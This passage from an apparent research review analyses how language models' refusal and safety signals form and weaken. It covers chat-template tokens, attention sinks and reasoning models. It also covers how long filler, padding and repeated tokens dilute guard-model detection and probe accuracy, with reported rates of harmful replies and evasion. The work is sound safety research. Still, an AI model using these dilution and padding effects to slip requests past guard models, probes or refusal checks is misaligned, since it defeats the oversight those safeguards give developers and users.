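| Gemma 2 2B, distilled | 19.6% | 23.4% | 26.0% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, original | 17.7% | 32.4% | 48.8% | 32.1% |
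| Qwen2.5 3B, distilled | 30.8% | 38.4% | 45.8% | 32.8% |

In the original models, every removal made harmful replies more common, and removing the role tags had a larger effect than removing the BOS and end-of-turn tokens. This fits the finding that harm is especially easy to detect at the role word. But in Gemma and Qwen, removing only the role tags led to more harmful replies than removing the whole template. If each part contributed separately to safety, removing the whole template should have had the largest effect. An incomplete template may therefore disrupt these models in a way that plain text does not.

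No single part explains the loss from distillation. Without BOS and end-of-turn tokens, the distilled models were still 6 to 9 percentage points less safe than the originals. Without role tags, the distilled models were less safe by 8 points in Gemma and 2 in Llama, but Qwen's distilled model was slightly safer than the original.

These removals are a weak test of the first-token sink because Budathoki and colleagues removed BOS together with the end-of-turn tokens, which can carry evidence from the request. The new first token may also have become the sink. A cleaner test would remove only BOS and measure both the attention to the new first token and the refusal rate.

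### Where reasoning models lose the refusal

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, so there are more positions at which its decision to refuse can change. Two studies of some of the same models found sharp drops in the refusal signal at different places. The shared models include two that both studies call R1-8B and R1-7B. DeepSeek made them by training a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 7 billion on the written reasoning of a stronger model.

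*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* tracked a refusal score at each position in the sequence. The score is the output of a classifier, σ(w · h + b), where h is the final-layer vector at that position and σ turns the result into a probability. In poorly aligned models, the score rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in well-aligned ones. It then dropped abruptly at the last few tokens, the fixed template that closes the reasoning. The drop was larger in deeper layers and smaller when the researchers cut the reasoning short.

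To find the heads that suppress refusal at this point, the researchers passed each head's output alone through the classifier. Removing 3% of the suppressing heads brought the share of harmful replies below 10%. The researchers did not remove more when testing replies, because that can make a model's text incoherent.

The classifier may not be measuring refusal alone. Its examples of refusal came from a set of harmful requests and its examples of ordinary answers from general conversations, so it could be detecting harm, refusal or both. The high score during reasoning, before the drop, might therefore mean that the model has detected harm but has no tendency to refuse. Removing the attention heads changed the replies, which is better evidence that something at the end of the reasoning suppresses refusal.

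As a remedy, *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* fine-tuned the models on the 700 examples with the largest drops, out of about 40,000. A prompt that scores 0.9 during the reasoning and 0.2 at the end has a drop of 0.7. The table compares this training set with others. Each cell gives the figure for R1-8B first, then R1-7B.

| Training examples | Number | Harmful replies, JailbreakBench | Harmful replies, WildJailbreak | Accuracy, MMLU-Pro |
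|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0%, 31.2% | 19.0%, 38.0% | 42.7%, 45.4% |
| Full set | about 40,000 | 2.5%, 1.0% | 2.0%, 1.0% | 40.7%, 42.9% |
| Chosen by a guard model | about 5,600 | 4.0%, 1.5% | 6.5%, 1.8% | 40.8%, 43.7% |
| Largest drops | 700 | 5.0%, 3.0% | 6.0%, 6.0% | 41.7%, 44.7% |

The small set recovered most of the safety gain, with a slightly smaller loss of accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. But no baseline used 700 randomly chosen examples, so part of the benefit may come from safety training of any kind.

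Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, instead place the failure at the start of the reasoning. They compared each reasoning model with an ordinary chat model from the same family, using refusal vectors taken from the chat model's safety-related heads. While the models processed a harmful prompt, their projections onto these vectors were fairly similar. At the first generated token, the reasoning model's projection dropped sharply while the chat model's stayed high. Relative to the average size of the projections, the gap widened by 189% for R1-8B, 100% for a 14B model and 20% for R1-7B.

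When Yang and colleagues forced the reasoning to begin with the word "Safety", harmful replies on the StrongREJECT benchmark fell from 37.4% to 4.5% in R1-8B and from 49.2% to 20.1% in R1-7B. Adding the refusal direction at only the first reasoning token reduced them to 7.4% in R1-8B and 15.0% in R1-7B.

They then trained a single artificial token placed at the end of every prompt. They changed only the token's vector, which has 4,096 numbers in R1-8B. For comparison, they trained another token for the beginning of the prompt. The last column of the table shows errors on XSTest, which mainly checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests.

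| Model and token | Harmful replies, StrongREJECT | Harmful replies, AdvBench | Harmful replies, WildJailbreak | Errors, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B, no added token | 37.3% | 35.0% | 50.8% | 5.2% |
| R1-8B, token at the end | 2.2% | 0.6% | 23.2% | 11.6% |
| R1-8B, token at the beginning | 41.9% | 37.9% | – | – |
| R1-7B, no added token | 49.2% | 50.3% | 52.7% | 13.2% |
| R1-7B, token at the end | 4.8% | 2.5% | 24.9% | 37.2% |
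| R1-7B, token at the beginning | 64.9% | 56.4% | – | – |

The token at the end nearly eliminated harmful replies to plain requests, but it was less effective against the jailbreaks in WildJailbreak and made both models refuse unnecessarily more often. The token at the beginning didn't help. The causal mask may explain the difference, because only a token after the request can carry information about whether the request is harmful.

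These interventions show that intervening at the first token is an effective way to change the outcome, but they are weaker evidence that the drop itself causes the failure. R1-7B had by far the smallest drop but gave more harmful replies than R1-8B, and R1-8B showed a noticeable drop on harmless requests too. Most replies began with "Okay" or "Alright", including those that ended in a refusal. The drop may therefore partly reflect a tendency to open with an agreeable word, and the model can still refuse later in its reasoning.

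The two accounts are compatible if the refusal signal falls at the start, recovers during the reasoning and falls again before the answer. But the studies measured different things, and neither followed both drops with the same method. In both studies, refusal weakens where the model moves from one part of the conversation to the next, and a small intervention near that point restores much of it.

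### Template tokens that are also sinks

Template tokens often draw disproportionate attention themselves. Su and colleagues list initial tokens, strong delimiters and tokens with little meaning as the usual sinks in models that generate text from left to right, and template tokens fit all three descriptions. Wong and colleagues examined a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters, in which the two template tokens after BOS become sinks at the same layer as BOS and remain sinks for as long. Like BOS, these tokens come too early in the prompt to encode a decision about the request.

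The closing template tokens can both be sinks and carry the decision whether to refuse. When Leong and colleagues exchanged the value vectors of these tokens, the replies changed, which shows that the vectors depend on the request. If such a token is also a sink, it acts as a broadcast sink for the heads that read the decision. Each head has its own value matrix, so the same token could be a no-op for one head and a source of information for another.

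*Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that when an image generator uses a language model to encode the user's description, the chat-template tokens are the generator's dominant attention sinks and also help convey what the picture should show. This makes a similar double role plausible in chat models, but it is only an analogy, because image generators do not refuse through the same mechanism.

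*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* (2026) found that sinks that form after a request can also push a model's activations away from refusal, and that weakening these sinks restores much of the model's refusal behavior.

Much of the evidence connecting the two mechanisms is still correlational. The grouping of vectors by harm and by refusal shows what can be decoded at each position, and attention shifts towards the template, but neither finding establishes that the refusal signal at the last template token comes from the harmfulness signal at the last request token. The template tokens could instead receive the relevant information directly from earlier words. An experimenter could test the link by copying only the vector at the last request token from a harmful prompt into a matched harmless one and measuring the refusal projection at the last template token.

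No published experiment appears to have measured, in the same heads, how strongly a closing template token acts as a sink and how much its value vector contributes to the decision to refuse. If the heads that attend most to the token are also the ones whose value vectors for it change most between harmful and harmless requests, the sink and the refusal decision use the same heads. If they are different heads, the two mechanisms share only the token, and weakening the sink in the heads that attend most to it should leave refusal largely intact.

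## Does added text dilute the safety signal?

Every other token a head can attend to competes for its attention with the tokens that carry the evidence of harm, whether those are the harmful words or a template token. A long document around a harmful request could therefore weaken the signal that leads to refusal, and one can calculate by how much for a single head.

### The arithmetic of dilution

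Suppose a head at the last template token can attend to H harmful tokens with score s_H, one sink with score s₀, and F filler tokens with score s_F. Adding up the softmax weights of the harmful tokens gives their share of the head's attention:

a = H·exp(s_H) / (H·exp(s_H) + exp(s₀) + F·exp(s_F)).

Suppose 20 harmful tokens each have a score of 4, a sink has a score of 8, and each filler token has a score of 0. The harmful tokens contribute 20 × e^4 ≈ 1,092 and the sink contributes e^8 ≈ 2,981, so without filler the harmful share is 1,092 / 4,073, or 27%. Each filler token adds 1 to the denominator, or 7.4 if its score is 2. The last column of the table shows the same head without a sink.

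| Filler tokens | Harmful share, filler score 0 | Harmful share, filler score 2 | Harmful share, filler score 0, no sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.8% | 26.8% | 100% |
| 100 | 26.2% | 22.7% | 91.6% |
| 4,000 | 13.5% | 3.2% | 21.4% |
| 30,000 | 3.2% | 0.5% | 3.5% |

Adding 100 filler tokens with a score of 0 barely changes the share, because they add only 100 to a denominator of 4,073. The share halves when the filler adds another 4,073, which takes 4,073 tokens with a score of 0 but only 551 with a score of 2. The filler's scores therefore matter as much as its length.

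The sink lowers the harmful share at every length, but it slows the relative decline as filler is added. 4,000 filler tokens cut the share by half with the sink and by almost four fifths without it. By 30,000 tokens the two shares are nearly equal, so removing the sink from this head would raise the harmful share far more in a short prompt than in a very long one.

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* argues the opposite, that a sink taking a fixed half of the attention hurts more at a million tokens than at four thousand. In the formula, however, the sink's share falls from 73% without filler to 9% with 30,000 filler tokens. It would stay fixed only if the head scored the sink higher in longer texts.

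With enough filler, a is close to (H/F)·exp(s_H − s_F), so doubling the filler halves the share. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves more generally that if the scores stay within fixed limits, every token's weight must eventually shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of tokens. To keep its attention concentrated, a head has to widen the gap between its scores, and *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that the gap must grow with the logarithm of the length. This growth is slow, so keeping the harmful share at 27% with 30,000 filler tokens would only require raising the harmful score from 4 to 6.4. The 2024 theorem doesn't establish how much dilution occurs at the lengths people use.

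A smaller share of attention also doesn't necessarily mean fewer refusals. If the harmful tokens' value vectors have a projection of 10 on the refusal direction and all other tokens' have 0, the head adds 2.7 along that direction without filler and 0.3 with 30,000 tokens of filler. The model might still refuse if 0.3 is enough, or if other heads score the harmful words higher. The formula also holds the scores fixed, but filler placed before the request could change them.

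### Guard models on long text

The clearest evidence of dilution comes from guard models. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) took short harmful and harmless passages from 17 existing safety benchmarks and hid them in Wikipedia text, with a total length of 256 to 32,768 words. They placed each passage at one of five positions, from the beginning to the end. To keep the filler neutral, they discarded any Wikipedia passage that a guard model in their filtering set labelled unsafe. Their main measure was unsafe recall, the share of harmful samples that a guard model labels unsafe.

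The 15 sets of results cover 13 guard models, two of which were scored under both a strict and a loose setting. Between the shortest and longest texts, unsafe recall fell by an average of 50 percentage points. The share of harmless samples labelled safe fell by only 1.3 points, so the models were not guessing at random on long texts. The table shows unsafe recall for five of the models.

| Guard model | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
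|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B (strict) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% |

GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B's performance fell least, by 14.8 points. Chen and colleagues did not include it among the six models they examined internally, so the reason is unknown. WildGuard's performance collapsed partly because, at the longest length, about 40% of its outputs were not valid labels, which counted as errors.

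Length alone might cause errors, for example if a text is longer than those a model saw in training. To separate length from dilution, Chen and colleagues made a second set of samples containing only copies of the harmful passage. The averages below cover the 13 models, with the Qwen3Guard models in strict mode.

| What fills the text | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Unsafe recall, 32,768 words | Change |
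|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral Wikipedia text | 76.0% | 25.1% | −50.9 points |
| Copies of the harmful passage | 85.4% | 67.5% | −17.9 points |

In the formula, copying the passage increases H while F stays at zero, so the harmful share rises with length. Recall still fell, which attributes roughly 18 points of the drop to length alone and about 33 to dilution. This split is approximate because each copy gives the model another chance to detect the harm, so the second row probably understates how much length reduces recall.

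With the same amount of filler, guard models detected harmful passages more often at the beginning or end of a text than in the middle. For prompts, this gap grew from 6.7 points at 256 words to 30.9 points at about 16,000. The formula has no term for position, so it can account for this only if a head's scores depend on how far away a token is.

Related filler also hurt 1.7 to 4.5 points less than random filler, although one might expect text on the same topic to compete more strongly for attention. Chen and colleagues suggest that related text keeps the model's representation of risk active. In the formula, such filler might take more attention but have value vectors that point towards the unsafe label.

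Unsafe recall also fell when the filler was something other than English Wikipedia. In the six models that Chen and colleagues examined most closely, it fell by 41 points with chat conversations, 35 points with computer code and 33 points with Chinese text.

### Where the attention went

Chen and colleagues measured attention in those six models from the last token before the label, averaged over all heads and layers. They calculated what share went to the harmful passage, to the filler and to everything else, including BOS, the guard model's instructions and the template tokens.

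As filler lengthened the text from 256 to 32,768 words, the share of attention going to the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. The filler's share rose, while the share going to BOS (the sink), instructions and template tokens fell slightly in most models, so the lost attention went to the filler. When copies of the harmful passage replaced the filler, attention to harmful content increased.

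In a single head with fixed scores, filler would reduce attention to the sink and to the harmful passage by the same proportion. The measured falls were unequal, probably because they are averages over many heads. Filler takes little attention from the sinks in heads with very strong sinks, which account for much of the attention to BOS, and takes more from heads that attend to the harmful passage. Even attention to the harmful passage fell far less than the 128-fold increase in length might suggest, as expected if most filler tokens have low scores.

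Chen and colleagues also measured a margin, the model's score for the unsafe label minus its score for the safe one. The average margin on harmful samples shrank in all six models, and in several models it fell below zero for many samples, which changed their label to safe. Across 48 combinations of model and length, attention to the passage correlated with the margin at 0.65 after controlling for length, and the margin correlated with recall at 0.83. The second correlation is unsurprising, since the margin determines the label. The first is more informative, but the 48 points come from only six models and are not independent.

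A minority of heads did much of the work. In each model, the 5% of heads that attended most to the harmful passage supplied 28–52% of all the attention it received. To find heads that pick out the passage at any length, Chen and colleagues computed

σ = (attention per token of the harmful passage) / (attention per token of filler).

In the single-head formula, σ equals exp(s_H − s_F). In the first example, this is about 55 with either 100 or 30,000 filler tokens. The heads were ranked by σ at every length, and the 5% with the best average rank were called retrieval heads. Most of these were 40–70% of the way up the network.

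They then compared each guard model with the general-purpose model its developers had started from. Ranking the heads by attention to the harmful passage gave a similar order in both models, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.96 at the longest length. But the top 5% of heads accounted for more of that attention in the guard model, by 8 to 20 percentage points. Training seems to have strengthened heads that could already find the passage instead of creating new ones. It is less clear what these heads respond to, because the internal measurements used only harmful passages. A question about weapons is also out of place in an encyclopedia article on botany, so a head that responds to out-of-place text would produce the same results.

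Two interventions on texts of about 8,000 to 32,000 words tested whether the lost attention matters. In the first, the researchers left only the harmful passage and the template visible, which raised unsafe recall from 47.8% to 70.2%. In the second, they hid the harmful passage and left an equal amount of filler visible, and the models still labelled 24.0% of samples unsafe. The models therefore probably label some long harmful texts unsafe without detecting the harmful passage.

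The second intervention multiplied the retrieval heads' attention to the harmful passage and rescaled the weights to sum to 1. Multiplying by 2, 4 and 8 raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points, while the same change to random heads had almost no effect, so the retrieval heads evidently contribute to detection. Multiplying by 8 raises a 3% share of attention to about 20%, which more than reverses a fivefold loss, but it recovered less than a third of the recall that hiding the filler did. Much of the damage must therefore occur in other heads or at other positions, such as those where earlier layers first gather the evidence.

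### Two remedies and their false alarms

If filler dilutes harmful text, one remedy is to give the guard model less text at a time. Chen and colleagues split each text into chunks of 64 to 512 words, ran the guard model on each chunk, and labelled the whole text unsafe if the model flagged any chunk. They also divided the attention scores in selected retrieval heads by a temperature τ below 1 before the softmax, which concentrates attention. Neither method requires further training.

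The second remedy, sharpening, helps only in heads where no sink outscores the harmful words by too much. Setting τ = 0.5 doubles every score. With 30,000 filler tokens, this raises the harmful words' share of attention from 3.5% to 67% in the head without a sink. In the head with a sink, it lowers their share from 3.2% to 0.7%, because the sink's lead over the harmful words also doubles.

σ compares the harmful passage only with filler, so a head dominated by a sink can still have a high σ. Selecting heads by σ therefore does not guarantee that such heads are left out, contrary to what Chen and colleagues argue. The improvement in their results suggests that few of the selected heads were dominated by a sink.

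*AdaRoPE* (2026) makes the related argument that no single length-dependent scaling of the scores can suit every head in ordinary long-context models. But uniform scaling is still common. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures to find the right document among a million tokens to dilution, and considers a method that multiplies all scores by a constant times the logarithm of the collection's size.

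The table compares the two remedies on the original benchmark, averaged over the six guard models. For both remedies, the system chose its settings based on the text's length and whether the text was a prompt or a reply, and it kept any unsafe label the unmodified model had given.

| | Unmodified | Chunking | Sharpened heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for unsafe text | 64.9% | 82.0% | 76.4% |
| Harmless samples labelled unsafe | 16.9% | 29.4% | 21.9% |
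| Tokens processed at 32,768 words, relative to one ordinary run | 1.0 | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Across this benchmark and four others, chunking raised the main score by an average of 22 points, and sharpening raised it by an average of 13. Models that were already robust gained little. Chunking did not improve PolyGuard's average, but it raised NemotronGuardV3's by 40 points.

Chunking avoids dilution but raises the risk of false alarms, because each extra chunk can trigger one. If each of 64 chunks independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, 47% of harmless texts would be labeled unsafe. In the experiments, 64-word chunks led to false alarms on 22% of harmless samples at 256 words and 75% at 32,768 words. With 512-word chunks, the rate at 32,768 words was 35%. Rates would probably be higher for ordinary documents, since Chen and colleagues had removed the Wikipedia passages most likely to trigger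 a guard model. Chunking also misses harm that is apparent only when distant passages are read together.

### Probes on long prompts

A developer can train a probe on the chat model's own activations instead of running a separate guard model. Whether filler dilutes the probe's signal depends on how the probe combines information from different tokens. Suppose it gives each of 20 harmful tokens a score of 10 and every other token a score of 0. The average score is 2 over 100 tokens but about 0.0002 over 900,000 tokens, while the maximum stays at 10.

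Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, ran into this problem at Google DeepMind while building probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes only on short conversations, then tested them on long prompts with harmful requests placed before, after or between large bodies of code. The harmless long prompts used for comparison averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

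| How the probe combines tokens | Harmful long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average with learned softmax weights | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| The same, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Maximum over single tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The second row is the closest parallel to an attention head, since its weights also come from a softmax over all tokens. Training on long prompts solved the problem but took 22 times the resources. Taking the highest ten-token average worked nearly as well with only short training examples. Taking the maximum over single tokens was riskier, and one larger version flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Guard models had a similar problem when given small chunks.

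The probe in the last row has few errors of either kind, so evidence of harm must survive near the harmful words even in a prompt of hundreds of thousands of tokens. The causal mask guarantees this when the filler comes after those words. The filler instead dilutes the summary of the whole prompt that is formed by the probe or at a later position in the model.

A probe that reads only the last token depends entirely on that token's summary of the prompt. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, built one that projects the last token's vector at each layer onto that layer's own harm direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the projection for harmful prompts stays near zero in the early layers and then rises steadily, while for harmless prompts it shows no consistent trend. A small classifier uses the shape of this curve to label the prompt.

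They then appended harmless text to jailbreak prompts. The table shows the F1 score of the standard probe and of a variant that uses only the highest projection at any layer.

| Harmless tokens appended | Standard probe | Highest projection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.3 | 85.9 |
| 50 | 85.0 | 85.4 |
| 100 | 83.7 | 85.0 |
| 200 | 81.5 | 83.8 |

Adding 200 tokens lowered the score by 4.8 points, about half of what the learned directions had gained over random ones, which scored 77.2. The worked example would predict almost no loss from so little low-scoring text. Either the added text drew more attention than the example assumes, or attention was not the main cause of the drop. The added text may also have changed which token came last, so that the probe read the end of the filler instead of the end of the request.

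The second method, max-pooling, cut the loss from 4.8 to 2.1 points. It is only a partial fix because it takes the maximum over layers but still uses a single token, unlike the probes that Kramár and colleagues built. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also found that last-token probes were consistently worse than probes that read every token at recognising high-stakes conversations. When no text was added, however, Mohammad and Bayazıt found that the last token scored higher (86.3) than an average over all tokens (84.1). Probing the last token seems to work well only when the request is close to it.

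### Refusal in chat models

None of these results shows that a chat model will answer a harmful request surrounded by filler. A chat model has to identify the request to answer it, so if it misses the request, it usually cannot comply, whereas a guard model that misses the request lets it through. Dilution should therefore weaken refusal less than detection.

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) report results that fit this expectation. In one condition, they inserted an explicitly stated harmful request at a random point in text from books and ended the prompt with a neutral instruction. Averaged over 15 models, the share of safe responses was 100% without the book text, 96% with 16,000 tokens of it and 95% with 64,000. Most models stayed above 90%, but Gemini 3 Flash fell to 55%.

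These figures probably overstate how often the models refused. Fu and colleagues counted a response as unsafe only if it completely fulfilled the request, so a confused or incomplete answer counted as safe. When they replaced the harmful requests with harmless ones, GPT-OSS 20B found the inserted request 95% of the time without book text but only 75% at 64,000 tokens. Some responses to harmful requests may therefore have counted as safe because the model failed to find the request.

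Agents, which carry out tasks over several steps using tools such as a search engine, behaved much less predictably. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four models harmful tasks and similar harmless ones, adding up to 200,000 tokens of padding where the model allowed it. They chose the easiest version of each task, with detailed instructions and a hint about which tool to use first, so that failures would be more likely to come from the padding. The table shows the results when random tokens followed the task.

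| Model | Refusal of harmful tasks | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to between 10% and 40% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell slightly, then jumped near the model's length limit | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested further |

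The range for Grok 4 Fast reflects a disagreement within the paper. The abstract gives a final rate of about 10%, but the main text says the rate halved.

Dilution could explain why Grok 4 Fast refused less, but not why GPT-4.1-nano refused more. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals. A model might decline a task because it can no longer work out what the task is, and GPT-4.1-nano was also failing at harmless tasks. Grok 4 Fast did not become more dangerous in this test as its refusals fell, because its ability to complete harmful tasks collapsed at the same time. The researchers used the models through outside services, which may have applied their own safety filters.

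They also compared four kinds of padding: random tokens, fiction, articles related to the task's category, and descriptions of other tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's completion of harmful tasks was highest with fiction, followed by related articles, random tokens and descriptions of other tasks. Grok 4 Fast showed no such order. For both models, performance declined more slowly when random padding came before the task than after it. But these comparisons measured how much of a harmful task the agent completed, which depends on both refusal and ability, so they don't show which padding weakens refusal most.

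The timing of an agent's refusal also matters, because an agent that refuses late may already have gathered information or taken other steps towards the harmful goal. Some agents refused only after using a tool, and the proportion of refusals that came this late was larger with longer padding, especially in Grok 4 Fast.

Few studies have measured the refusal signal itself as text accumulates. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) found that refusal-related activity in the later layers of reasoning models weakened as harmless reasoning grew longer, as we would expect if added text dilutes the signal.

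Older evidence suggests that the content of added text can matter more than its length. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 2024 models on risky instructions accompanied by web documents. The Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the documents grew longer. GPT-4o became much less safe with the first 500 words and then hardly changed, even at more than ten times that length.

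In another test, Lu and colleagues kept the length constant and varied the content. Random words and unrelated documents had similar effects, but all four tested models were least safe with documents relevant to the instruction. This may be because a relevant document makes a risky instruction look like an ordinary request to summarise or rewrite, and supplies material for an answer. Another explanation is that relevant text attracts more attention and so dilutes the instruction more, like the filler with a score of 2 in the worked example. That is less likely, because related text did slightly less damage than random text in Chen and colleagues' guard models.

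## What meaningless tokens do besides taking attention

Padding tokens are added text with no content. When software processes several prompts together, it pads the shorter ones to make them all equally long, then hides the padding with the attention mask. If a developer forgets the mask, the model treats the padding as part of the prompt. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) reproduced this mistake in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* by placing up to 128 unmasked padding tokens before each prompt in ten chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

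### What unmasked padding did

Padding damaged the older and smaller models most. In both Llama 2 models and Qwen 1.8B, replies became much worse with four or more padding tokens. When asked whether it was human, Llama 2 7B answered sensibly with four, returned nothing with eight, and produced unrelated words and digits with 16. The Gemma models wrote about as well as they did without padding at every padding length tested.

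Himelstein and colleagues tested safety only in Llama 3.1 8B, using 200 harmful requests. The model refused most of them with fewer than 32 padding tokens, but with 128, Llama Guard 3 classified 77.5% of its replies as harmful. The margin of error for 200 prompts is about 6 percentage points either way, so the main uncertainty is whether other models behave similarly. Padding changed this model's activations and text quality less than Llama 2's, so it could still write a harmful answer. A Llama 2 model might stop refusing only because it could no longer write sentences.

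The paper also measured how well the models' activations separated 128 harmful prompts from 128 harmless ones. The separation showed no clear trend with padding, although it fell slightly in most models. The refusal direction recomputed from padded prompts drifted from the original mainly in the older and smaller models, roughly the same pattern as in the activations.

Neither measure can detect a shift that moves all prompts equally. Suppose harmful prompts have an average projection of 6 on the refusal direction, harmless ones have 1, and the model refuses when the projection is above 3. If padding lowers every projection by 4, the averages become 2 and −3. The groups are as far apart as before, and subtracting their means gives the same direction, but the model now answers the harmful prompts.

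### Too few tokens for simple dilution

In the previous section's example of a head with a sink, 128 filler tokens with a score of 0 would lower the harmful words' share of attention only from 26.8% to 26.0%. Halving the share would require each filler token to have a score of about 3.5, nearly as high as a harmful word's score of 4. Tests on longer texts by Fu, Shahgir and colleagues are also evidence against simple dilution, because even thousands of tokens of book text made harmful replies only slightly more common on average.

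*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) found that length alone had little effect on retrieval. The models had to recall a four-digit code stated somewhere in a text. With neutral filler, Qwen2.5 1.5B stayed at least 96% accurate, even at 32,000 tokens. Filler made of similar statements about codes, some of which contradicted the right one, reduced accuracy to between 11% and 21%. Across five models, the amount of attention on the correct statement predicted errors far better than length did.

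If padding draws little attention, it must weaken refusal in some other way. But Himelstein and colleagues did not report how much attention the padding received, and padding tokens might have much higher attention scores than ordinary filler.

### Repeated tokens can become sinks

Padding usually consists of copies of one token, and such copies can all become sinks. At the first token, a head's result is simply that token's own value vector v. If the second token is identical, the head averages two copies of v, and the weights make no difference:

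αv + (1 − α)v = v.

The same holds for every later copy, so all the copies have the same vector in every layer and acquire the massive activation that normally marks the first token. Gu and colleagues proved this for models that encode position only inside the attention calculation, as Llama models do. When they fed Llama and Mistral models a single repeated token, no head had a first-token sink by their measure, because attention spread over all the copies. GPT-2 XL adds position information to each token's vector, which keeps the copies distinct, and 62% of its heads still had a first-token sink.

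Fu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Needs to Focus*, found the same uniformity in value vectors. In ordinary text, the first token's value vector in Qwen3 4B had a length of 0.46, while the next 14 tokens had value vectors with lengths from 2.6 to 4.8. When the input was one repeated word, the length was about 0.46 at all 15 positions they listed.

In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) tested what makes the first position special by forcing the 16th token of ordinary text to attend only to itself. The share of heads with a sink at that token rose from 0.1% to 74% in Llama 3.2 3B. It also rose in four other models, though only from 4% to 15% in Mistral 7B. When a sequence repeated one token except for a single different token, only the copies before the different token became sinks, although this pattern was weak or inconsistent in two of the five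 models.

Multiple sinks would make 128 tokens far more disruptive. The table shows the result in the worked example if every padding token scores as highly as the sink.

| Padding tokens acting as sinks | Harmful words' share of attention |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26.8% |
| 4 | 6.8% |
| 32 | 1.1% |
| 128 | 0.3% |

The example fits the safety result only partly. In the example, the first few sinks take most of the lost attention, whereas Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept refusing with up to 16 padding tokens. A threshold could explain the delay. In Liu's experiments, Qwen2.5 1.5B answered almost perfectly until the correct statement's share of attention fell to about 35%, and then errors rose steeply. Sinks would also take attention from every word in the request, including the words the model needs to carry it out. For lost attention to explain the result, refusal would have to depend on the affected heads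 more than understanding does.

Whether the padding tokens became sinks depends on what came before them. If BOS comes first, each copy of the padding token also averages in BOS's value vector. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, proved that the last copy's vector still approaches that of a lone first token as the number of copies grows, because the share of attention going to the tokens before the copies shrinks towards zero. This can take many copies, since heads in the first layer of Llama 2 attend more to tokens that differ from the current one. If BOS's attention score is 3 higher than each copy's, BOS gets 14% of the attention after 128 copies and 0.5% after 4,000.

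In their measurements, sinks appeared after about 450 repetitions in Llama 1 7B, 1,000 in Llama 2 7B, 1,200 in Mistral 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B. Some words never became sinks in Llama 2. Llama 3 8B is the closest of these models to the one in the padding safety test, and the test's 128 padding tokens are far fewer than 4,000. The sink explanation is therefore plausible only if the padding came before BOS, where even the first padding token would be a sink. Himelstein and colleagues do not specify the order or which token each model used as padding.

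Yona and colleagues showed that repeated-token sinks can disrupt a model's behaviour. Models asked to repeat a word many times eventually wrote unrelated text, and an edit that stopped the extra sinks from forming largely prevented this. But none of these studies measured refusal, so the hypothesis that repeated-token sinks weaken refusal is untested.

### Small contributions that add up

Padding might also affect refusal without drawing much attention. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024) found in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attack Against Large Language Models through Silent Tokens* that special tokens that receive little attention can still move a model's internal states for harmful prompts towards those for harmless ones. However, they compared attention in only one head of one model.

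Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, describe how this could happen. They added long runs of meaningless punctuation before mathematics questions and found that each added token received almost no attention in the first layer. But the tokens had nearly identical value vectors, so their contributions pointed the same way. If a head's original result is y, the new result is approximately

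y′ = (1 − w)y + wv,

where w is the total attention to the added tokens and v is their shared value vector.

If each of 128 tokens gets 0.1% of the attention, their combined weight w is 0.128. With value vectors of length 1, identical tokens add a vector of length 0.128. Unrelated value vectors would mostly cancel and add about 0.011. Varied filler made of ordinary tokens falls in between. With the average cosine of 0.2 that Cunningham and Muça Cirone found in Llama 3.1 8B, it would add about 0.058, so repeating one token instead would roughly double the shift.

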